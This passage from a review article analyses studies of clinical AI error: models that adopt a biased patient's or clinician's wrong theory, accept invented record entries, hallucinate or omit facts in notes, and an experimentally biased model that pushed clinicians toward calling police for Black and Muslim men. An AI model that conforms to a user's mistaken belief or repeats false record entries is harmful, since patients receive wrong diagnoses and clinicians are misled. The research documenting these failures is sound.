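| Model that talked to the patient | It decides: neutral patient | It decides: biased patient | o1-mini decides: neutral patient | o1-mini decides: biased patient |
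|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 78.5% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 78.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 85.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% |
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% | – | – |

With a biased patient, GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing, and 81% of its wrong answers matched the patient's own theory, as did 47% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Zuo and colleagues compare these figures with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. That comparison slightly overstates the patient's influence, because the patient's theory was the most plausible wrong option and would have been chosen more often than the others anyway. The falls in accuracy are better evidence that the patient's opinion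 caused the errors.

The last two columns show the results when a stronger model checks a weaker one's work. Zuo and colleagues present the arrangement as a success, and for most of the models it was. But o1-mini lost only 2 points to the biased patient when it held the conversation itself, compared with 5.5 to 14.8 points when it read another model's conversation. When GPT-4o was the interviewer, handing the decision to o1-mini made the results slightly worse. Perhaps the first model had already followed the patient's theory in its questions and comments, or had failed to ask about the facts that contradicted it. The study did not try to separate these explanations. A doctor who reviews an AI's summary of a patient interview is in much the same position as o1-mini reading another model's transcript.

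Instructions to the models helped less than they did in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues. Telling a model to look out for the patient's bias changed its accuracy by between -2.5 and +7.8 points. Telling it to consider all relevant medical aspects raised its accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points.

The simulated patient was always wrong and never conceded, which makes the test harsher than an ordinary consultation. Real patients often know something the record does not contain, as the man in London did, and a model that learned to discount their opinions would lose that information. The test was lenient in another way, because the facts that contradicted the patient's theory stayed in the conversation, where a careful reviewer could have found them. A real patient who is convinced that chest pain is indigestion may never mention that it comes on when climbing stairs.

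### False entries in the record

A false statement in a medical record is likely to be more persuasive than one from a patient, because a professional seems to have written it. In a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Omar and colleagues gave six models 300 written cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or disease that does not exist. On average, the models treated the detail as real or elaborated on it in 66% of cases. This fell to 44% when the researchers added a short caution to the prompt. GPT-4o did best, failing in 53% of cases without the caution and 23% with it.

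The same group later ran the test on GPT-5, which failed in 65% of cases without the caution and about 8% with it. It was therefore worse than GPT-4o by default but much better with the caution. This suggests that GPT-5 could recognise most of the inventions but usually didn't flag them unless the prompt included the caution.

A caution can work in this test because the false detail is a disease that appears in no textbook, so a model can recognize it as doubtful. Most false entries in real records are probably more ordinary, such as a real drug that the patient never took. An entry like that contradicts no medical knowledge, and a warning that the record might be wrong doesn't identify which part is wrong. The London record contained both kinds of error. A model or a clinician could have noticed that a hospital in "Health City" was unlikely to exist, but type 2 diabetes is too common for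 the false diagnosis to stand out.

The type of document matters too. In February 2026, Omar and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that they had tested 20 models on several kinds of text containing false medical claims. The models accepted about 32% of the claims overall, but about 47% of those in hospital discharge notes and 9% of those in social-media posts. The posts contained common health myths, which the models' training data probably refuted many times, so the appearance of the document may not explain the whole gap.

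Giving a discharge note more weight than a social-media post is reasonable, and doctors do it too. But a doctor who weighs sources the same way as the model will tend to miss the false claims that the model was most likely to accept.

Even a true entry in a patient's record can mislead. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* illustrates anchoring in a language model using the example of a patient with a history of epilepsy who is brought in after collapsing. The heart tracing shows complete heart block, a failure of the heart's electrical signals that can itself cause a collapse, but the model diagnoses a seizure because of the history. A tired doctor who knows about the epilepsy could easily make the same mistake, and would then see that the model gives the same diagnosis. In this example at least, both the doctor and the model have the heart tracing, which is evidence against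 a seizure.

### Poor images

An image classifier's input depends on how someone took the picture. In the experiment by Edström and colleagues described in the first section, the AI tool's accuracy on the same five patients ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe. This doesn't show that some operators are reliably worse than others. If each patient counted as one case, chance alone would produce about the same range among 20 equally skilled operators whose scans each had a 75% chance of being classified correctly. To find out whom to retrain, a hospital would need many more scans from each operator.

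*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a cleaner test of the effect of equipment, in which Assaad and colleagues gave a model images of the same 100 thyroid cell slides from a laboratory scanner and from a smartphone. The model's AUC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen cancerous slide as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.978 with the scanner and 0.895 with the phone. It therefore put about 2% of such pairs in the wrong order with scanner images and more than 10% with phone images. Varying the colours artificially during training raised the smartphone score to 0.960, so developers can prevent some of these errors if they know which devices people will use.

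A clinician may be better placed to catch this source of error than the others, because a blurred or badly lit image often looks bad. But a change in colour or compression that a person ignores may degrade the image for software. An operator can also take a sharp, well-lit picture of the wrong part of the nodule, and whoever reads it later will have no reason to doubt it.

The review also distinguishes between reading stored images and live scanning, where the operator chooses what the AI system receives. The mammogram and pathology experiments gave every reader the same stored images, so they could not capture errors introduced by the person holding the probe. In a live scan, that person may also review the output.

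### Why the two may err together

A clinician and a model may make the same mistake because they reason alike, as well as because they share a source. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports on a study in *NEJM AI* that found language models were prone to human cognitive biases when giving clinical recommendations. In many cases, the biases were larger than those of practising doctors. NEJM Clinician (2024) concluded from several studies that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini-1.0-Pro could reason like experts and were open to the same biases as people.

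This is a reason to expect shared errors, but it doesn't establish them. Two people prone to anchoring can still make different mistakes if they anchor on different things. But in a hospital, the doctor and the software often start from the same cue. In the study of emergency visits by Ly and colleagues, doctors tested less often for a blood clot when the triage note mentioned heart failure. A model that used the note as input would have the same cue. If it gave that cue at least as much weight as the doctors did, it would be least useful in the cases where they needed a check.

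Newer models may be harder to mislead. In the tests by Lopez and colleagues, a misleading clinician hardly affected Gemini 3 Pro but badly affected GPT-4o. A model that ignores the cues that mislead doctors could catch errors that a colleague would also make. A hospital that wants a model to catch such errors should test how it responds to misleading cues, because a high score on cases without them doesn't show this.

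Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, describes a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, probably the review by W. Michael Brode that Bihorac discusses. According to the paper, a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's accumulate rather than cancel out. Brode recommends that doctors form their own assessment before consulting an AI and wants developers to build that step into their software.

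The claim that errors accumulate is too strong as a general rule. In the trials by Guo and Chanda and their colleagues, clinicians made considerably fewer errors with a model than without one, which could not have happened if the two sets of errors were added together. The clinicians and the models had mostly gone wrong on different cases, or at least for different reasons. The claim fits much better where one party's error becomes the other's input. A doctor's wrong suspicion makes the model's answer worse, and a model's wrong answer makes the doctor's diagnosis worse. Whether the error grows with each pass is unknown, because the experiments have generally tested one direction at a time.

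Forming a view first, as Brode recommends, may protect the doctor from the model's influence, but if the doctor then includes that view in the question, it can influence the model's answer. Lopez and colleagues suggest getting the model's list before entering one's own reasoning, at least with models that conform easily. A doctor can follow both recommendations by first writing the assessment somewhere the model can't read it.

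### A hypothetical case of compounding

In an invented case, a 72-year-old woman's record lists amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug that often makes the ankles swell. A doctor prescribed it 14 months ago, but she never collected it, and nobody took it off the list. She now has swollen ankles and gets slightly breathless on the stairs because she has early heart failure.

A patient's record wrongly lists amlodipine. Before her appointment, software compares her medication list with other documents and finds the drug in a hospital letter from last spring, but the hospital had copied its list from the same record. Her doctor reviews the result and sees two documents that match, so studying them more closely would only be reassuring. To find the error, the doctor would have to ask her what she takes or check whether a pharmacy ever dispensed the drug. American doctors may soon face this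 task often. According to Seugling, Medicare guidance updated in November 2026 allows AI to reconcile medication lists for annual wellness visits if the clinician reviews the result.

The doctor then asks a language model whether amlodipine could explain new swelling in both ankles, but leaves out the breathlessness, which the patient mentioned only in passing. Both problems with the question are visible on the doctor's screen, since it names only one possible cause and omits a symptom. If the doctor had asked what causes both swelling and breathlessness, without mentioning a drug, heart failure would probably have been near the top of the answer. Asking without naming the drug would be a weaker check if the software reads the record automatically, because it would find amlodipine there anyway.

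The model identifies amlodipine as the likely cause, recommends replacing it and links to a guideline. This answer passes Ashoo's three checks, described in the previous section, because the guideline exists, it lists swelling as a side effect, and the recommendation makes sense for a woman who takes the drug. The doctor's skill at spotting hallucinations doesn't help, since the model has invented nothing. The error is the assumption that the patient takes amlodipine. A doctor could find it by asking which facts would change the recommendation if they were false, then spending a few seconds checking with the patient whether she takes the drug.

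Instead, the doctor approves the change, because the recommendation agrees with the record and with the doctor's own suspicion, and the ankles are plainly swollen. Listening to the patient's lungs, or ordering a blood test for strain on the heart, might still have exposed the error even if no one doubted the medication list, because neither result would have come from the record. Telling her in person to stop taking amlodipine might also have exposed it, because she could have answered that she had never started. But the instruction goes out as a written message, and she ignores the part about a drug she doesn't have.

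An AI scribe drafts a note that attributes the patient's swelling to amlodipine and records that the doctor has stopped the drug. The doctor signs it. Another program adds amlodipine to the list of drugs the patient can't tolerate, and the summary for her next visit repeats all of this. Six weeks later, a second doctor finds a diagnosis, a drug reaction and a change of treatment that are consistent with one another, but all three are based on a prescription the patient never collected. The simplest check, asking what she takes now, would no longer reveal the mistake because amlodipine has been removed from her current list.

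But the second doctor has evidence that the first did not. Swelling from amlodipine should fade after a patient stops taking it, and this patient's has not. If the doctor examines her ankles before reading the explanation, or asks whether changing the drug helped, the explanation starts to look wrong. If the swelling had gone down for some other reason, the answer to the same question would have seemed to confirm the false history.

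### Which links researchers have measured

Researchers have measured several steps in this chain, but seldom more than one at a time. Omar and colleagues tested how a false entry affects a model's answer, and Lopez and colleagues tested how a doctor's suspicion affects it. The experiments in the two previous sections measured how a wrong answer affects the clinician's decision. None of these studies measured how often a drug list contains a false entry that matters, or how often a clinician's mistaken decision misleads the next clinician.

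Multiplying the results of these studies would give a nearly meaningless estimate of how often false entries lead to wrong decisions. Models accepted about 47% of false claims in discharge notes, and participants in the study by Choudhury and colleagues accepted 50% of wrong recommendations, which gives a product of about a quarter. But the two figures come from different models, tasks and kinds of error. The participants also had an accurate case to compare with the recommendation. A doctor whose record contains the same false entry as the model's input has no such comparison and would presumably accept the recommendation more often. On the other hand, many false entries are irrelevant to the question a doctor is asking.

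An experiment by Zuo and colleagues comes closest to measuring how an error passes through two links. In it, o1-mini read other models' conversations, and a patient's false belief that had passed through one model still lowered the accuracy of o1-mini, a stronger model. But o1-mini, unlike a clinician, could not examine the patient or ask another question. The evidence on people consists only of individual cases. In London, an AI system's false summary entered a patient's record and led to an invitation for an eye screening. This case shows that an error can pass through the later links, but not how often that happens.

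A trial of the whole chain is feasible. Researchers could add a false drug entry to simulated records, hire actors to play patients who know what they really take, and pass each clinician's note to the next. Some clinicians would have to work without AI, because doctors misread drug lists and copied each other's notes long before language models existed. The first doctor in the invented case might well have blamed amlodipine without AI. Without that comparison, a trial could show how far a false entry spreads, but not whether AI makes it spread further.

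## Clinicians' confidence that they can correct a biased system

Clinicians seldom know in advance that a record contains a false entry, but they may have heard, in a training course or on the news, that AI systems can be biased. It seems reasonable to think that a doctor who knows this can allow for the bias, as people allow for a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy.

A person can correct for a scale if they know that it reads two kilos too high for everyone. To correct a clinical AI system in the same way, a clinician has to know which patients the bias affects, in which direction and by how much. A general warning that AI can be biased contains none of this information.

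### What a correction requires

If a clinician misjudges the direction of a model's bias, the correction makes the error larger. One of Jabbour and colleagues' biased models overestimated the likelihood of heart failure in patients with a high body mass index. A clinician who had heard that AI tends to miss disease in heavier patients might have raised the model's estimates further.

Even when clinicians know exactly how a system is biased, they may find that knowledge hard to use with individual patients. For example, a system might miss a disease in 10% of the sick patients in group A and 20% of those in group B. If one in ten patients in each group has the disease, and the system wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients in both, then a patient with a negative result has a 1.2% chance of being sick in group A and a 2.4% chance in group B. A clinician who knows both figures may still be unable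 to tell which negative results are wrong.

Out of 1,000 patients in group B, 830 would get a negative result, and 20 of those would be sick. Reducing the misses to group A's level would require finding ten of the 20. If nothing else sets the sick patients apart, about half of the 830 would need a second test that makes no errors. A hospital could adopt such a policy or lower the system's alert threshold for group B, but a doctor who reviews one result at a time can't achieve the same reduction by staying alert.

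### Why one clinician's experience is a poor guide

A clinician may see too few patients to detect a bias by using the system. Suppose the system misses 10% of sick patients in group A and 20% in group B, and a clinician sees 60 sick patients from each group in a year and eventually learns of every miss. The clinician should expect 6 misses in group A and 12 in group B. But the difference between the groups varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.9, so the expected gap of 6 is only about 1.5 standard deviations. A hospital network with 3,000 sick patients in each group should expect 300 and 600 misses, a gap of about 11 standard deviations, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

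| Sick patients in each group | Misses that come to light | Expected in group A | Expected in group B | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | All | 6 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 60 | One in three | 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 60 | Half in A, a quarter in B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3,000 | All | 300 | 600 | 11 |

The second row is closer to ordinary practice, because patients with a missed disease often go to another clinic. More than a quarter of clinicians there would hear of at least as many misses in group A as in group B. In the third row, patients in group B are less likely to come back to the same doctor, and the expected gap disappears. That could easily happen if the patients the system serves worst also have the least steady access to care.

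Clinicians can also see a bias that isn't there. If the system missed 15% of the sick patients in both groups, about one clinician in six would still see a gap of six or more missed patients in a year. A clinician who divided the same 120 patients by sex, then by age, ethnicity, weight and language would have a better than even chance of finding at least one gap that large, assuming each split produced two equal groups and the comparisons were independent.

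Experience can make clinicians confident because they remember the errors they caught. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors and never hears about the rest knows only of successes. In *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, an interview study on heart care, clinicians described finding coronary disease on scans that the software had reported as normal or low risk. One of those patients later had bypass surgery. When clinicians disagreed with the software, they doubted it and treated patients according to their own reading. These corrections were valuable and would give anyone confidence, but clinicians would have no disagreement to remember from cases where they and the software both missed the disease.

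Users do sometimes notice that a system is biased. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British interview study, a biomedical scientist reported that an AI system had under-read certain cell abnormalities in patients from minority groups. Laboratory staff are probably better placed to notice such a bias, since they see far more samples than a doctor sees patients. The scientist and colleagues responded by double-checking everything. This was a good choice because it doesn't require knowing how large the bias is, but it uses up much of the time the software was meant to save.

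### What clinicians know and how confident they are

Nearly 67% of the clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, Healthcare Dive reported. The researchers suggested that this might partly explain why participants failed to correct the biased predictions. That is possible, but even the participants who knew about such biases did not know which patients this model got wrong. To test the explanation, researchers would have to tell a random half of the participants about systematic bias before they saw the cases.

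*Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) concludes that clinicians are probably unaware of how widely algorithms are used in health care and of their potential for bias. It attributes this to busy schedules and a lack of training in appraising algorithms. Clinicians instead trust professional organisations and developers to vet the tools.

*Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Hantel, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) reports a mail survey of a random sample of US oncologists, conducted between November 2022 and July 2023. The questionnaire was completed by 204 oncologists, a response rate of 53%. About 77% agreed that oncologists should protect patients from biased AI, but only 28% were confident that they could tell how representative the data behind an AI model were.

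The article's summary describes the 28% as confident that they can protect patients from biased AI, but the survey question doesn't support such a broad claim. A doctor could correctly judge that a model's training data were representative and still miss a serious bias, such as the one described in the first section, which came from using past costs as a stand-in for need.

Hantel and colleagues also report that 66% (103 of 156) of those who accepted responsibility for protecting patients were confident. This can't be right, because only 57 of all the respondents were confident. If the 103 were the doctors who lacked confidence, then 53 of the 156 who accepted responsibility were confident (34%), compared with 4 of the other 48 (8%). On that reading, doctors who felt able to judge the data were more willing to accept responsibility, but most of those who accepted it did not feel able to carry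 it out.

When the researchers described an approved AI system that chose a different treatment from the doctor's, the most common response, given by 37% of respondents, was to present both options and let the patient decide. This respects the patient's wishes but is a weak safeguard against bias, because the patient usually knows less about the system than the doctor does.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, surveyed 75 people in late 2024. Only 23 were physicians, and most of the others were medical researchers or data analysts, although the paper calls it a clinician survey. Thirty expressed high trust in AI outputs, 25 moderate trust and 12 low trust. Of those who answered a question about what they had done when they met a hallucination, 85% said they had checked other sources, and 11 people said they had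 ignored the error.

The 85% covers only hallucinations that respondents noticed, so it is not a detection rate. In the simulated encounters described earlier, junior clinicians noticed 15.8% of hallucinations. Kim and colleagues did not ask how confident respondents were that they would catch an error or correct a bias. They asked only how confident respondents were in the opinions they had just given on the causes and limitations of AI. Thirty-one people named biased training data as a cause of hallucinations, so at least some respondents knew about bias in the data.

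Clinicians seem much surer of their own diagnoses than of their ability to judge software. In *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, a 2026 survey, most clinicians who combined several kinds of information believed their assessments were more accurate than those of a statistical method or AI. Earlier research contradicts this belief, and clinicians' confidence has proved a poor indicator of their accuracy. Clinicians who think they are better diagnosticians might also think they can correct a biased system. But the surveys don't show that most clinicians think they can, and the more common problem among Hantel and colleagues' oncologists was that they had a duty they weren't confident they could perform.

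### Confidence compared with performance

No published study appears to have asked clinicians how reliably they could spot and correct biased outputs and then tested the same clinicians. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether clinicians' confidence about bias is justified. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, points out that there is no validated test of whether clinicians can recognise bias or judge how far to trust an AI output. The most widely used questionnaire on digital health skills dates from 2006 and measures how skilled people feel, and people consistently feel more skilled than they are.

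Evidence from outside medicine suggests what such a study might find. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their performance by about 4 points. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, cites the same research and a second study to claim that people who rely more on AI detect fewer of its errors without becoming less confident.

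*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) came closer to testing the belief that awareness is enough. In the last of its three experiments, 243 people recruited online judged whether pictures of invented tissue samples showed more dark or light cells. The simulated AI was wrong about every sample with 60% dark cells, which made up a sixth of the total. One group got the AI and a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, a second got only the AI, and a third got only the warning.

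| Group | Errors on the affected samples | Errors on such samples later, with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI and warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Warning, no AI | 4% | 6% |

About 85% of the people who had the AI and the warning said they had noticed errors in its advice. On average, they estimated its error rate at 20%, close to the true 16.7%. Yet they followed it on about a third of the samples it got wrong, in a task that people could do almost perfectly without the AI. Some participants followed the AI far more than others, so those who noticed no errors could account for part of this. But even if those people had followed it every time, the participants who noticed errors must still have got about a fifth of these samples wrong.

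The last column shows that after the AI was switched off, people who had used it without a warning still made its characteristic mistake more often than people who had never seen its advice. This is more worrying for anyone who plans to correct the software using their own judgement. The warning seems to have reduced this after-effect. In the previous experiment, the same warning also lowered errors while the AI was on, from about 30% to 17%, so awareness can help. However, the participants weren't clinicians, and they knew only that AI can be wrong, not which samples to watch.

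Repeated practice with a system may not be enough for people to learn to correct its errors. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after using the system repeatedly and receiving an explanation of how it worked. They also gave examples of successful oversight, including child welfare experts who corrected wrong recommendations.

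### How overconfidence could reach patients

No published study appears to directly link clinicians' overconfidence about correcting bias to patient harm. There is some evidence for individual steps between the two, and the rest is conjecture.

Before any patient is involved, a hospital might accept a poorly tested system because a clinician will check its output. An interviewee in *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of software for diagnosing rare diseases, expected people to trust something more "where the doctor is involved". Another wanted a good randomised trial, as for a new heart drug, so a doctor's involvement would not be enough for everyone.

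Clinicians, developers and hospitals may each rely on someone else to have tested the system. Clinicians trust developers and professional bodies to vet algorithms, while the developer or the hospital can point to the clinician who reviews each output. In a survey by Hantel and colleagues, about 91% of oncologists thought developers should be responsible for legal problems caused by AI, and 47% thought physicians should share that responsibility. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to a decision is unlikely by itself to prevent harmful outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. It is not known how often hospitals have bought badly tested products for this reason.

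Overconfident clinicians might also review less closely, since someone who expects to recognise a biased output at a glance has little reason to reopen the scan. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. In *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, a 2026 survey of 56 users of fracture-detection software, 54 felt more confident when it flagged a fracture. Only 32 felt more confident ruling one out when it flagged nothing, and 21 disagreed that it helped them do so. The users were therefore more cautious about negative results, which can harm patients when the software has missed disease. But if such software missed more fractures in one group of patients, the confidence of those 32 would be least justified for that group. The survey doesn't show whether anyone looked less carefully as a result.

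Senior clinicians may be especially likely to think that they are less prone than their junior colleagues to being misled by AI. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees worried about AI that is wrong but sounds certain. A consultant surgeon thought that "a junior doctor may not feel able to question it". Many of the experts in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* thought AI would improve accuracy mainly for less experienced colleagues.

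*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable, which gives experienced clinicians some reason for confidence. But even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues did much worse when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

Clinicians might correct in the wrong direction, but this remains conjecture because none of these experiments told them the direction and size of a bias and then measured how they adjusted for it. A software update could cause such an error even if the clinician's correction was right at first. Suppose a risk score reads 10 points too low for one group, and a doctor gets used to adding 10. If the developer then fixes the fault without telling the doctor, the doctor's adjusted scores will be 10 points too high, and those patients will get tests and drugs they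 don't need.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following an output more readily when it fits a stereotype. If a clinician accepts a prediction of violence more readily for a Black patient than for a white one, the clinician's review can create unfair treatment even when the software is fair. Clinicians who are confident in their own fairness could find this harder to notice.

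*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports a relevant experiment, although it was designed to test something else. In it, 438 clinicians from the US and Canada read eight summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis hotline. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency, and the clinician had to send either medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was Black or white and whether the summary identified him as Muslim.

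Some clinicians had no AI. The others saw output from a fair language model or from one trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The output was either a recommendation to call the police or medical help, or a flag on some calls for risk of violence. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that clinicians called the police more often for Black or Muslim men.

| What clinicians saw | Odds ratio, Black vs white | Odds ratio, Muslim vs religion not mentioned |
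|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Fair recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Fair flag | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 |

Only the ratios for the biased recommendation were statistically distinguishable from 1. If clinicians had called the police for 30% of the white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 40% of the Black men in the same situations. These clinicians showed no bias without AI, but that did not protect them from biased recommendations. Their training didn't seem to help either, since 516 people without clinical expertise had almost the same ratio for Black men, 1.55. However, clinicians did not follow the model's biased flags, perhaps because it flagged so many calls that they found it unreasonable.

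The row for fair recommendations is the one relevant to selective adherence. The fair model suggested calling the police equally often for all groups. If clinicians had followed that suggestion more readily for Black or Muslim men, they would have called the police for them more often, but they didn't. The estimate for Muslim men is too uncertain to rule out a modest effect. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that stating a man's race explicitly may have put participants on their guard, and that a name or an accent might have produced a different result.

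In a larger European experiment reported by the EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission research group, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. They were as likely to follow one as the other, so they evidently did not filter out the unfair advice. The group concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This result isn't selective adherence, which would require the professionals to treat the same advice differently depending on whom it concerned. Selective adherence among clinicians is plausible but unproven.

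### Too little confidence

Telling clinicians to doubt themselves more would create problems, because the purpose of their review is to overrule the software when it is wrong, and that takes confidence. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, participants' confidence in their own first answers fell even though the answers got no worse.

Distrusting the software also has drawbacks. The AHRQ brief warns that clinicians who don't trust AI tools may leave them unused and lose their benefits. In an earlier account of the hiring and lending experiment, the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. This protected some applicants from the discriminatory AI, but it also limited the benefit of the fair AI, which did reduce gender bias.

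A clinician who distrusts a biased system only for the group it disadvantages can widen the gap between groups. Suppose the clinician alone would miss the disease in 15% of the sick patients in group A and 30% of those in group B, while the system from the earlier example misses 10% and 20%. If the clinician follows the system for everyone, the gap is 10 percentage points. If the clinician ignores it only for group B, misses in that group rise to 30% and the gap doubles to 20 points. To avoid this mistake, clinicians would need to know their own miss rates in each group, but 60 patients a year are too few to measure those rates, just as they are too few to measure the system's.

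## What has been observed in hospitals and clinics

Experimenters know which outputs are wrong because they planted the errors or have an answer key. In a hospital, someone has to find the errors by comparing the AI system's original output with the patient's record, then check whether they remain in the version the clinician signed. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department that tracked errors this way.

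Researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to receive a discharge document either made from a standard template or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. Clinicians could edit each draft before signing it. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

| Error in the AI drafts | Found in drafts | Clinicians fixed | Left in the final document |
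|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

Because there were so few errors, the plausible ranges for the detection rates are wide, about 61% to 93% for unsupported statements and 13% to 48% for abbreviations. But the ranges don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, unless the model repeated one or two mistakes across many drafts. The overall detection rate of 55% falls between the two ranges, so it doesn't describe either kind of error well.

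Doctors probably notice an unsupported statement because they have just seen the child and don't remember any such thing. A wrongly expanded abbreviation appears where they expect a phrase and may sound like ordinary medical language, though some of these errors are less subtle. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model used in Kenyan clinics read "FGC", shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Clinicians know their own shorthand, so when such an error survives, they most likely didn't notice it.

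None of the 117 final documents contained a discrepancy that the trial's assessors rated as seriously consequential. Only 58 of the documents were AI-drafted, so the true rate of such discrepancies in AI-drafted documents could still be as high as about 5%. Families understood the two kinds of document about equally well.

### Why counting edits does not measure detection

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%), but this high rate does not show that their review was thorough. They fixed only 24 errors of the two kinds in the table, so at least half of the edited drafts must have been changed for some other reason, such as style. Twenty errors remained, about one for every three documents.

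A low edit rate is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that the drafts were good or that nobody read them properly. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions in which residents (doctors in training) edited AI-generated summaries less than physician-written ones. Senior doctors who then reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts. Automation bias could explain this, but the AI drafts may also have contained more errors to begin with, in which case more would survive even if the residents caught the same share.

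Editing can also remove correct material. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 cases by hand and with AI drafts. The edited AI notes scored higher than the handwritten ones for completeness, correctness and usefulness, but lower for completeness than the unedited drafts (4.23 against 4.34 on a five-point scale). The physicians may have cut details on purpose, so the edits didn't necessarily make the notes worse. The median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds by hand to 32 seconds with AI drafts, which leaves little time to check a draft against anything but memory.

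More careful review could use up the time that AI drafts save. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small trial with simulated records in Kyoto, physicians who reviewed AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute faster than those who wrote from scratch. The margin of error ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower. Referral letters took longer with AI drafts.

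Hospitals often report how much of the AI's text clinicians keep. *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at a Dutch academic hospital. Epocrates, a medical reference service, describes another, in which physicians used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges. Clinicians keep text both when it is right and when they miss a mistake, so adoption is weak evidence of safety. The second pilot also collected detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries. Raters judged that 88 had no potential for harm and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. If the raters were the physicians using the tool, their ratings can't include errors they overlooked.

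To measure how well clinicians catch errors in AI drafts, a hospital has to keep the unedited draft, have someone else list its errors, and check which ones remain in the signed version. Yesil recommends comparing drafts with final records, but that comparison alone shows only what changed. Even a careful auditor who uses the patient's record as the standard will count a false entry copied from it as correct.

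### What the published error rates are shares of

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, measured errors before any clinical review. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of recorded mock consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, or 1.47%. They also found that the notes left out 1,712 clinically relevant sentences from the transcripts, or 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences spoken. Most of what was spoken didn't need to be in a note.

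An average note had about 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations, a ninefold difference. The two percentages above differ by only a little more than a factor of two because a transcript is almost four times as long as a note. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely to be "major", meaning that it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment (44% against 17%). But there were still more major omissions than major hallucinations (286 against 84). Omissions are probably also harder for a reviewer to catch, since there is no wrong sentence to notice.

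The averages combine 18 tests, each with 25 consultations and a different prompt or method, so no single product had these error rates. One method, which first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes. A better one produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. In another comparison, notes written by clinicians had slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes but fewer omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which develops such software, and they used a 2023 model.

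A much higher figure comes from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, which evaluated a tool in its record system that summarises patients' records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that an automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual claims and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

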